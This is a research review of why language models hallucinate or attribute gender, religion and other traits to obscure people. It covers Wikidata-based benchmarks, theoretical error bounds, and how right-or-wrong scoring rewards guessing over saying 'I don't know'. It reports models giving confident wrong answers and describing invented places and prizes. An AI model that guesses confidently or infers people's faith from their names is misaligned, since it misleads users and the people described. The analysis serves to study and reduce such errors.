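All of this concerns models trained on triples, so it does not show how a language model trained on ordinary text will behave. But it is relevant to a popular remedy for hallucination, connecting the language model to a knowledge base. This may well make the model's answers more accurate, but it also passes on any skew in the knowledge base. Kraft and Usbeck give the example of a graph that contains only male US presidents. Even if every entry were true, a system that generalised from them would wrongly conclude that a woman cannot become president.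 They accept knowledge graphs as records of historical facts but not as a basis for inferring people's attributes.

Testers can use a well-sourced knowledge base entry to settle whether a model is right about one person, but the proportion of Muslims among the entries is not a sensible estimate of the proportion of little-known people who are Muslim.

### Few links do not mean little text

The 2023 benchmark's limit of two links in T-REx is a weak test of obscurity. Every person in T-REx has had a Wikipedia article, so each probably appears somewhere in the training text. People may also have written a lot about someone Wikidata barely covers. The LGBTQ archive, for example, has published biographies of 468 people who have no Wikidata page, and it has recorded long interviews for some of the others.

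The cutoff may also select by gender. In the subset that Radstok and colleagues used, the average woman was the subject of 3.49 triples and the average man of 5.41. If T-REx has a similar gap, a limit of two links will select a disproportionate number of women. Someone who compared these subjects with famous ones would then partly be comparing women with men, and could mistake a gender difference for an effect of obscurity.

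Software might make this worse. Kraft and Usbeck report that one program for finding names in text made more mistakes with women's names, and that several did worse on average with non-white names than with white ones. If the T-REx software has the same weakness, some people have few links only because it missed their names.

A limit on links probably still removes most celebrities, which may be enough for a rough comparison. But it can't show that a model was never trained on a sentence about the person. For models with public training text, such as OLMo, a tester can search that text for the person's name, as Mozafari and colleagues did.

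### Why testers use Wikidata anyway

Wikidata is probably the best source available at this scale. It has gender entries for millions of people, many of them obscure, and even its sparse religion data covers far more people than a researcher could look up by hand. Asking thousands of private individuals about their sexuality would be slow and intrusive, and paying annotators to judge from names and photographs would repeat the bots' mistake.

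Wikidata also archives every edit, so a tester can find out whether a gender entry came from an interview or from a bot that guessed it from a first name such as "Alice". Other researchers can rerun the test on the same dated copy and get the same key. These are advantages over a private data set, but they only help if somebody checks the entries. A careful tester would drop entries without a source, accept every value recorded for a person and treat blanks as unknown. The key would then be much smaller, especially for gender if many of the bots' entries have no better source. But a few hundred entries based on people's own statements would be more useful here than a hundred thousand guesses from names.

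Dated copies have a drawback for the people in them, because if volunteers delete a badly sourced claim about someone's sexual orientation from Wikidata, the claim remains in every benchmark that has already copied it. Wikidata marks some kinds of personal information as a possible threat to privacy, though gender is not among them, as the magazine *American Libraries* notes.

On the other hand, old copies of Wikidata may become more valuable as answer keys. Researchers have begun to use language models to write Wikidata entries, so far on subjects such as academic conferences. If editors let models fill in people's gender or religion, a later benchmark could mark one model's guesses against another's.

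## Why do models invent more about little-known people?

A model can learn a fact about someone only from text that contains it, and for a little-known person there may be one such sentence or none. This lack of text doesn't explain why the model gives an answer anyway. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

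Kalai and colleagues attribute invented answers partly to how developers train models and partly to how they test them. Recent measurements support much of this account, although some models say less about little-known people.

### Facts that follow no pattern

The argument about training goes back to Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out Amina Kowalczyk's. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns, so a model can spell correctly in a sentence that wasn't in its training text.

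Alan Turing found a way to estimate how many arbitrary facts a body of text has missed. If a text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once, his method gives an estimated 20% chance (200 ÷ 1,000) that the next statement will concern someone who hasn't appeared yet. This is because a sample in which many people appear only once has probably missed many others.

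If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, and users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never encountered. When the model gives a date for one of these people, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. As a rule of thumb, the model should therefore hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

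The proof still holds if the model memorises all the one-off facts perfectly. Their number only indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data. A test made up entirely of obscure people would contain far more of these missing facts than ordinary questions do, so its error rate could be much higher than 20%.

A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know". It usually won't do so after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, because pretraining makes models roughly calibrated. Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, if nearly every sentence that begins "Her birthday is" continues with a date, a calibrated model will nearly always give a date too, even for a person it has no information about.

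The 2023 version contained only statements, not questions. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it also treated the source of the training text as the only standard of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia. A correct guess at Kowalczyk's religion would count as a hallucination if Wikipedia did not mention it. The 2025 paper adds questions and the option of abstaining, and counts only false answers as errors.

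### The bound in full

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, whatever method the developer uses to train the model:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The terms are:

- err is the probability that the model gives a false answer, when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. Abstaining is not an error.
- N is the number of training examples, each of which pairs a question with its answer or with "I don't know".
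- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by N.
- m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. If this differs between questions, m is the smallest such number.
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It takes all the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/m, and compares how often the model gives such answers with how often they occur in the source of the training text.

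With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the bound for birthdays is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With one million examples, it is only about 8%, so the rule of thumb is reliable only for very large amounts of text.

Pretraining should keep δ small. If a model gave its high-probability answers too often, scaling down their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change. But hallucination is not inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a reliable database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be badly calibrated.

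Kalai and colleagues also give an upper bound. They describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training examples. For the remaining questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate satisfies

err ≤ sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N

where M is the largest number of possible wrong answers. In the birthday example this comes to about 20%, so the lower bound is not far from the best that a calibrated model can do.

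The theory fits some everyday observations. Training text often mentions the capitals of countries, and models rarely get them wrong. The theory is less able to explain invented books and articles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an expanded version of the argument published in *Nature*, point out that most publications appear many times in training text, on web pages, CVs and reference lists. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict a lower bound, but it means that rarity is only one cause of invention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that neural networks are poor at storing this kind of information.

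### When there are only two possible answers

If the only possible genders are "male" and "female", m is 1 and 2/m is 2. The singleton rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is always negative and gives no information about gender. For a question about religion with ten possible answers, 2/m is 0.22, so the bound is useful only if the singleton rate is above 22%.

A better proof would not fix this. δ depends on answers with a probability above 1/m, which is 1 for gender. No probability can exceed 1, so δ is zero for every model, including one that answers "I don't know" to every question and never makes an error. A lower bound that covers such a model cannot be higher than zero.

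The upper bound still applies, and with only one possible wrong answer it is roughly half the singleton rate. If 20% of gender facts appeared exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 10% by guessing at random between the two answers for people it had no information about.

Another theorem in the 2025 paper covers tests that do not accept "I don't know". It compares how often a model answers wrongly with how often it misclassifies proposed answers as right or wrong, where an answer is classified as right if the model gives it a high enough probability. With C choices, the first error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the second. With two choices, that factor is 1, so a model that could not tell whether "male" or "female" was right would misclassify half the proposed answers and get at least half of the genders wrong. The 2023 benchmark was close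 to such a test because its instructions to the GPT models were to fill in the blank with probable words.

Real models do much better than that because gender is not an arbitrary fact. Suppose first names indicate gender correctly for 95% of people. A model that has read nothing about 100 people, but has learned which names are common among women and men, will get about 5 of their genders wrong, compared with 99 or 100 of their birthdays. A model that ignored names could still use the base rate. If it always answered "male", it would be wrong for only 24% of the men and women counted in Wikidata in 2022, all of them women.

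Training text also indicates a person's gender more often than their birthday. Almost any paragraph about a person contains "he" or "she", but their birthday may appear only in an obituary.

For both reasons, hallucinations about gender should be rarer than hallucinations about birthdays, but unfounded attributions need not be. In the example, the model assigns all 100 genders without any knowledge of the people, and 95 of its answers happen to be right. The theorem covers only false answers, so it explains hallucination but not unfounded attribution in general. Religion probably falls between gender and birthdays, since it has more possible answers than gender and weaker name cues. For sexual orientation, a model can rely on the base rate instead of the name.

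### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training, which follows pretraining and includes alignment training, could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who use these scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

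Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for example, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which is a slip.)

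Take three guesses about Amina Kowalczyk. A random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Let "Islam" have a 60% chance, and "female" 95%. The average scores for answering are:

| Guess | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | Lose 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| Religion | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

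Without a penalty, all three guesses score better than abstaining. A penalty of 3 points makes it better to abstain on religion, but even 9 points is not enough to make it better to abstain on gender, which would take more than 19. The penalty discourages guesses that are likely to be wrong, but a guess based on a reliable stereotype is usually right. A tester who objects to unfounded attributions even when they are correct would need a different rule, such as giving no credit for a gender inferred from a name.

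In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice and then checks whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. The 4,326 questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that is not limited to people. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
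|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds, but judged by accuracy alone, it appeared to make every model worse. When the question stated the penalty for errors, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

Claude Opus 4.5 also became more accurate when told to guess. It initially abstained on about a third of the questions. When the instructions said that abstaining would earn nothing and that it should make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. The other three models had abstained on at most 7% of the questions, and their accuracy hardly changed.

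These results show that accuracy scores penalise a safeguard. It is plausible that developers have rejected safeguards for this reason, but that is much harder to establish, and these results don't show it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so tests with stated penalties are less like ordinary use. This safeguard, like rewording the question, would do little to reduce guesses based on names.

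### How much more do models invent about obscure subjects?

The clearest recent measurements by popularity are about rivers, natural disasters and car models. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, chose 1,000 of each and divided them into three tiers by Wikipedia page views. They asked three models to write about every one of them. A program then split each text into 25 to 30 separate claims and checked these against Wikipedia. The shares of claims that it found support for, in English, were:

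| Model and subject | Well known | Middle tier | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5, cars | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B, rivers | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B, disasters | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B, cars | 53% | 48% | 32% |

The third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, performed much like Llama. The theory predicts this pattern, and the drop is proportionally larger for the two smaller models.

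The checking method may account for some of the drop. The program counts a claim as unsupported if it can't find the claim in the Wikipedia article, and articles on obscure subjects tend to be short. So Braslavski and colleagues repeated the check with additional pages from a Wikipedia search. GPT-5's score rose slightly for obscure rivers, from 50% to 53%, but fell for well-known ones, from 74% to 66%. The gap shrank from 24 points to 13, and the gaps for disasters and cars shrank almost as much. The smaller gaps aren't necessarily correct, because the program reads only five paragraphs per claim and less relevant pages may have displaced the useful paragraphs. But well-known subjects scored higher under both methods for every model and every kind of subject, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

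Braslavski and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simpler check, which compared the river lengths in the models' texts with those in Wikidata. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for well-known rivers and 99 km for obscure ones, even though obscure rivers are generally shorter. GPT-5 also gave a usable length for fewer of the obscure rivers than Qwen did (420 against 507), so it may sometimes have left out a length when its confidence was low.

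### Post-training can make wrong answers more confident

If developers' tests reward guessing, post-training might produce models that guess with more confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open models before and after post-training on 22,267 questions, more than half of them from PopQA. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the words of its answer, and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence.

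Before post-training, the models gave between 38 and 104 of these confident wrong answers. Afterwards they gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. They also gave more confident right answers, but the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. Among the PopQA questions, confident errors were most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 page views a month, a range that excludes celebrities and the most obscure subjects.

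The first half of this result fits the theory well, since the models were close to calibrated after pretraining. They made many errors but gave most of them low probabilities. The theory also allows a model to stop making errors if it abstains more and is no longer calibrated, but these models lost calibration by becoming more certain of wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues also examined how one of the models, Mistral-7B, ranked other possible words when it gave a confident wrong answer. The right answer was often very far down the ranking, which suggests that the model had no usable knowledge of the fact, rather than narrowly preferring a wrong answer to the right one. The same test would not work for gender, because the right answer is nearly always close to the top.

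One study attributes most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models themselves rather than to the chat format, the prompt layout used with post-trained models. Its own results are more mixed. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. A tester who compares two models should therefore use the same format for both, or report both formats.

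For 68% of the confident errors, the models kept giving the same wrong answer when the question was repeated. A safeguard that depends on disagreement between answers would miss most of these errors. All five models are small by current standards, at 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest models may behave differently.

### Some models say less about obscure subjects

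Most of these tests ask about a fact that the tester has chosen, but Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, let the model choose which facts to give. They give it a subject's name and ask for everything it knows, as triples, or an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. They measure precision, the share of the model's triples that Wikipedia and other web pages support, and recall, the share of the facts on those pages that the model's triples cover.

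In June 2026 they tested three models on 600 subjects, divided into tiers by the number of statements about each in Wikidata:

| Model | Precision: least known | Middle | Best known | Recall: least known | Middle | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 64% | 62% | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 43% | 48% | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 43% | 43% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

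DeepSeek V3.2 fits the simple account, since it was more accurate about better-known subjects. GPT-5.4 does not, because although it covered more of the facts about well-known subjects, a smaller share of its statements about them were supported.

The wording of the prompt probably explains some of this, because it suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that lists 100 facts about a celebrity will have to include less certain ones, but it can stop after five safe ones about somebody obscure. Even the least-known subjects each had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so they were not very obscure. Low precision also doesn't necessarily mean that many of the triples were false. In the main experiment, with 20 models, the reference pages contradicted only 7% of the triples and neither supported nor contradicted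 44%.

Even so, the result limits what one can conclude from tests that require an answer. Kalai and Vempala's argument is about facts missing from the training text, and a model may leave those facts out when the question doesn't require them. GPT-5.4's errors might rise steeply with obscurity if a tester required it to state each person's religion, but not at all if the tester asked an open-ended question about each person.

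Giordano and Razniewski also tested 100 subjects in each of ten categories, and all three models scored lowest on people on a measure combining precision and recall. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other category. Of the triples it gave about people, the reference pages supported 69% and contradicted 5%. The figures were 29% and 10% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 41% and 21% for Llama 4 Scout. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that GPT-5.4 was abstaining deliberately, perhaps because of safety training. If so, an empty list is weak evidence that the model has no information about a person.

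A model's settings can also affect how often it answers. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects when set to reason briefly, but for only 15 when set to reason at length. With longer reasoning, its recall rose from 17% to 31% and its precision fell from 71% to 54%. Newer models do not consistently give less information. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 had the highest precision, at 86%, but covered only 17% of the facts. The later GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 covered more facts with lower precision.

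None of the three models reliably returned an empty list for things that do not exist. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 names, such as "Valdora Strait" and "Helios Prize for Digital Arts". GPT-5.4 produced triples about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. Most of the names were not people's, but a model that describes invented places and prizes would probably describe some invented people too.

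### Errors about facts that the model knows

Missing facts cannot explain every false answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose the other. On 2,925 questions, with web search turned off, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. For many of the errors, the model answered correctly when asked separately about the facts it needed.

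Hu and colleagues argue that frequently mentioned facts can cause errors, whereas Kalai and Vempala's argument attributes errors to facts that are mentioned too rarely. In Hu and colleagues' example, a model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The model may choose Einstein because training text connects him with relativity so often that the word "not" has too little effect.

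A difference in fame is not enough to cause such an error, though. Hu and colleagues expect models to do better when the training text often discusses the two candidates together, because the models may then have learned to tell the two apart. Little-known people seldom appear alongside the famous people they resemble, so models may also have more trouble distinguishing them. But a multiple-choice question about two scientists is quite different from an open question about one person's religion. The experiment is also better evidence that models fail to use information they have learned than that they do so for obscure people in particular.

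### Would a web search help?

One remedy for missing facts is retrieval, which means giving the model relevant documents, usually from a web search, before it answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination in general, but add that a search may find nothing conclusive, and a model that gets no points for "I don't know" then has the same reason to guess as before. Inconclusive searches will be more common for obscure people, many of whom have never stated their religion or sexual orientation online.

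A search can also find the wrong person. Braslavski and colleagues counted eight Colorado Rivers on Wikipedia and found that more obscure subjects have less distinctive names. The same is presumably true of people. A model that retrieves an article about a different Amina Kowalczyk could confidently give a wrong answer and cite a genuine source for it.

Few studies directly test how retrieval affects models' answers about the gender, religion or sexual orientation of obscure people. Braslavski and colleagues gave additional Wikipedia pages to the program that checked the claims, not to the models that wrote them, so their mixed results are not evidence about retrieval. A proper test would compare the same model's answers about the same people with and without search, and count abstentions separately from wrong answers.

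## Where does the answer come from when the model does not know the person?

A model with no information about Amina Kowalczyk can still take a name cue from "Amina" or rely on the prompt prior, the answer that the prompt's wording favours. The prompt prior can be very strong. In a set of prompts that Saynova and colleagues examined, GPT-2 XL completed "is affiliated with the religion of" with "Islam" every time. A model can also give the most common answer in its training text. It may call a stranger "male" or "Christian" because so many sentences there are about men and Christians.

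These sources often favour the same answer. If GPT-2 XL answered "Islam" for Kowalczyk, the cause could be the name Amina or the phrase before the blank, and the answer alone would not show which. Since 2019, researchers have developed ways to tell the sources apart, mostly with questions about birthplaces, citizenship and languages.

### Names that give the answer away

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) looked at BERT's answers about the native languages of French-speaking actors. BERT was right about Jean Marais, whose first name is typically French, but it answered "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi and "Spanish" for Sylvia Lopez.

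LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names") is a subset of LAMA that leaves out the questions a name gives away, in order to measure how much BERT relied on names. One of its two filters, string match, deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This filter removed 12% of all the questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The person name filter uses BERT's own associations with names. For Jean Marais, it prompts BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language", then does the same with "Marais". If "French" is among BERT's top three answers for either name, it deletes the question about Marais's native language. The filter removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

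The table gives the percentage of facts for which the model's first answer was right:

| Model | All questions | After the string match filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| BERT-large | 30.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| BERT-base without the names | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.2 |

The person name filter lowers BERT-base's score by an average of 2.1 points over more than forty relations, but it applies to only seven of them. On those seven, the drop must have averaged roughly 13 points.

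BERT may have known some of the deleted facts as well as being able to guess them. In the version shown in the last row of the table, Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia's text and links about that subject. The filters hardly changed this version's score, so the deleted questions were probably easier for a model that could use the names, rather than just easier in general.

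The person name filter doesn't cover religion, and LAMA has no questions about gender. A similar filter for gender would remove nearly everyone with a recognisably male or female name, leaving mostly people with gender-neutral names such as Robin or Kim.

### Prompts that favour the same answer for everyone

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested whether BERT's answers changed when the facts did. They built a data set, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 Wikidata relations as LAMA, but made every answer to a relation equally common. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its facts on average in LAMA, but only 8% in WIKI-UNI.

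BERT-large answered in much the same way on WIKI-UNI as on LAMA. Its five most common answers made up 52% of its completions, compared with 58% on LAMA, but its accuracy fell from 30% to 16%. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, leaving prompts like "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT's answers without a subject correlated at over 0.6 with its answers when it had one. They call this "guided guessing", because the prompt supplies the likely answers and the subject has only a small effect on the choice.

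This also explains why some odd prompts score well. On LAMA's questions about where people worked, BERT got 11% right with the prompt "used to work in" and 40% with "was born in". The second prompt has a different meaning, but the places BERT tends to give after it happen to match LAMA's answers better.

In another experiment, each question came after ten solved examples, none of which contained the right answer. Accuracy on religion rose by 33 points. Whenever a wrong answer became right, the original answer had not been a religion. The examples helped BERT supply the right type of word, but they helped it much less to choose between words of that type. Across all the relations, the correct answer rose in the ranking of candidates of its type in 33% of cases, fell in 31% and kept the same rank in the rest.

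A prompt prior partly reflects which answers are common in general, so it is hard to separate from the third source. Changing the wording is a rough test. If the answer changes, the prompt was responsible, and if it stays the same for every wording and name, the model is probably defaulting to a common value. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models mostly gave "Christian" or "unaffiliated" as a person's religion and seldom gave Hindu, Jewish or Muslim, which looks like this kind of default. In *DAIQ* (2025), models had to infer a user's gender from a question with no explicit clue, and some gave "male" as a weak default along with a statement that there was no evidence.

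Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to establish that word counts in the training text cause such answers, and don't merely go along with them. The direct test would have been to retrain models on altered text, which was too expensive. Instead they compared pairs of possible answers that were as similar as possible, except that one appeared most often with the subject, or with the phrase in the prompt. They estimated these effects on the chance that BERT would choose an answer, in percentage points:

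| Feature of the training text | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| It contains the exact sentence | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| The answer is the most common one with that phrase | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| The answer is the most common one with that subject | 18.5 | 19.8 |

The last effect can produce errors about famous people. Training text often mentions Barack Obama and Chicago together, so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace. When the text barely mentions a person, their name rarely appears alongside any place, so the phrase should influence the answer more than the word counts do. The estimates depend on the assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both the word counts and the answers. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this assumption.

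### How PRISM sorts recall from guessing

Saynova and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a method called PRISM, which builds a separate set of examples for each model. It applies three criteria to a prompt and the model's answer:

- The answer must complete a fact, which means that it has to be of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace.
- It must be confident, which means staying among the model's top three across at least five wordings.
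- It must not depend on a shortcut, or heuristic, such as the form of a name.

The criteria define four scenarios. These examples are from GPT-2 XL:

| Scenario | Completes a fact | Confident | Free of heuristics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | No | – | – | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | – | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
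| Heuristics recall | Yes | Yes | No | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → "Canada" |
| Exact fact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

For the heuristics scenario, the researchers used an online generator to name invented people, such as Balo Windhair. The names included 1,000 in the style of the game Dungeons & Dragons and 200 each that sounded German, Korean, Russian, French or Japanese. The researchers discarded any name that matched an entry in Wikidata.

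Three filters test where the confident answers about these invented people came from. The first checks for words that the name and the answer share. The second asks the model which country or city the name is common in, and checks whether its answer about the person is among the top ten replies. The third replaces the name with "He" or "She" and checks whether the answer is still among the top ten. By these tests, GPT-2 XL called Hirashima Hideyoshi a citizen of Japan because of the name, and Balo Windhair a citizen of Canada because of the rest of the prompt.

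GPT-2 XL gave another 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects that none of the filters caught. It placed "Nina Schopenhauer" in philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" in anthropology, perhaps by confusing them with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. A model may therefore also base its guess on a famous namesake, and it could do the same for religion.

Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 completions by GPT-2 XL from CounterFact, a data set that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. Of the 510 that probably rested on heuristics, 335 showed signs of prompt bias, 155 of name bias and 20 of both. The subjects of 365 completions were too obscure, and 172 of these completions were also among the 510. Only 478 of the 1,209, or about 40%, passed all the checks and probably came from recall.

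The audit included the religion prompts that GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam". In a few cases, including these, scrambling the subject's name made the answer more likely, so the name can hardly have been the source of the answer. But all the completions in the audit were correct, so it doesn't show how often GPT-2 XL would also have answered "Islam" for a Buddhist.

PRISM covers seven relations, none of them gender, religion or sexual orientation, partly because it excludes relations where a few answers dominate. It would need changes to work for gender. Both "male" and "female" would often be among a model's top three answers to every wording, so almost any answer would count as confident. Both would also usually be among the top ten answers after "He" or "She", so the prompt filter would flag nearly everything.

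### What differs inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every word. Attention updates these numbers by moving information from one word to another, while feed-forward layers transform the numbers for each word separately. Earlier research suggested that models retrieve facts in the middle feed-forward layers, at the last word of the subject's name.

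Saynova and colleagues checked this with causal tracing. They scrambled the name, which made the original answer less likely, then restored the model's original internal numbers at one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. The decisive place for exact recall was the one earlier research had identified. For guesswork and generic text, it was in the late layers at the end of the prompt. No single place stood out for heuristics.

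They also blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL this cut the probability of the answer by about 80% for recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. Answers based on the prompt became more likely, while answers based on the name became only slightly less likely. The second result is surprising, and the researchers say it needs further study.

An equal mix of the three fact-completing scenarios produced a result that looked like recall, although two thirds of the examples were not recall. Earlier studies that treated every correct answer as recall could therefore have missed that some of those answers were guesses.

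A small program trained on the tracing results identified the scenario correctly 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. That is encouraging, but PRISM's recall examples all concern fairly well-known subjects and its heuristics examples all concern invented ones, so the program may partly have learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. It would be more useful here if it could detect a guess about a real but obscure person.

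Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied the wrong answers of two newer models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on more than 12,000 Wikidata questions. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because it relied on something the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it "unassociated".

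LLaMA's answers about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia were 94% unassociated errors, 1% associated errors and 5% correct. For the most-viewed subjects, the figures were 34%, 14% and 52%. Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct recall, so detectors found them less easily than unassociated errors, which looked different. Training a model to decline also worked better on unassociated errors, with a refusal rate of 82% against 33% for associated errors.

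This suggests that most wrong guesses about obscure people are the more detectable kind. Names may still play a part in them, because a name could influence an answer without passing a threshold based on famous people like Obama. Cheang and colleagues also count every correct answer as a recalled fact, which would misclassify thousands of lucky guesses on a question about gender.

### Do good scores on obscure subjects show knowledge?

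Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, asked whether language models could fill gaps in Wikidata. They thought LAMA made this look too easy, since all its subjects have Wikipedia pages. Their data set, WD-Known, is a random sample of Wikidata with nearly four million triples about three million subjects, covering the same 41 relations as LAMA.

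They sorted BERT's answers from most to least probable and measured what share of the facts it could cover before its precision fell below 90%. For the makers of products, this share was 86% on LAMA and 3% on WD-Known. For people's native languages, it fell only from 68% to 61%. For religion, it was zero on both. Searching for a better prompt raised the share for religion to 21%, and further training with a larger vocabulary raised it to 27%. Both methods learned from other answers in WD-Known, so part of the gain may come from learning which religions are most common there.

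In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, using 1,000 examples per relation. Averaged over the relations, 28% to 53% of the models' answers were right. The range was 53% to 85% for native language and 16% to 47% for religion. When the researchers kept only GPT-3's most confident answers, of which 90% were right, those answers covered 70% of the facts about native language but only 2% of those about religion.

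Most of the evidence suggests that the models did well on native language because it is easy to guess from a name, not because they had learned about these people. In the BERT study, people checked 50 confident predictions about native languages that were missing from Wikidata and accepted 82% of them. But only 16% of the subjects had an English Wikipedia article, and BERT learned mainly from English Wikipedia and books. The researchers took the result as a sign of "high generalization capability". In this report's terms, most of these answers were unfounded attributions that happened to be true.

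Even the 82% needs some care, because it combines the 48% of predictions for which the checkers found evidence with another 34% that they only rated plausible. A checker may find it plausible that Marcus Adams speaks English for the same reason that BERT predicted it.

The GPT study also says that the models presumably often estimate a person's native language "entirely from their name". Another result fits this explanation. With the top Google result added to each prompt, GPT-3 could no longer reach 90% precision on native language for any share of the facts. The study found that misleading text did more harm than useful text did good. A guess from the name would often have been better than one from a web page about something else.

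Elazar and colleagues expect a good model to make an educated guess when a fact is absent from the training text, such as an Italian birthplace for someone with an Italian name. This is reasonable for a list of suggestions that volunteers will check, and Veseli and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 could supply 27 million statements for Wikidata at about 90% precision. Guessing is much harder to defend for religion, because it would mean recording people's faith based on their names.

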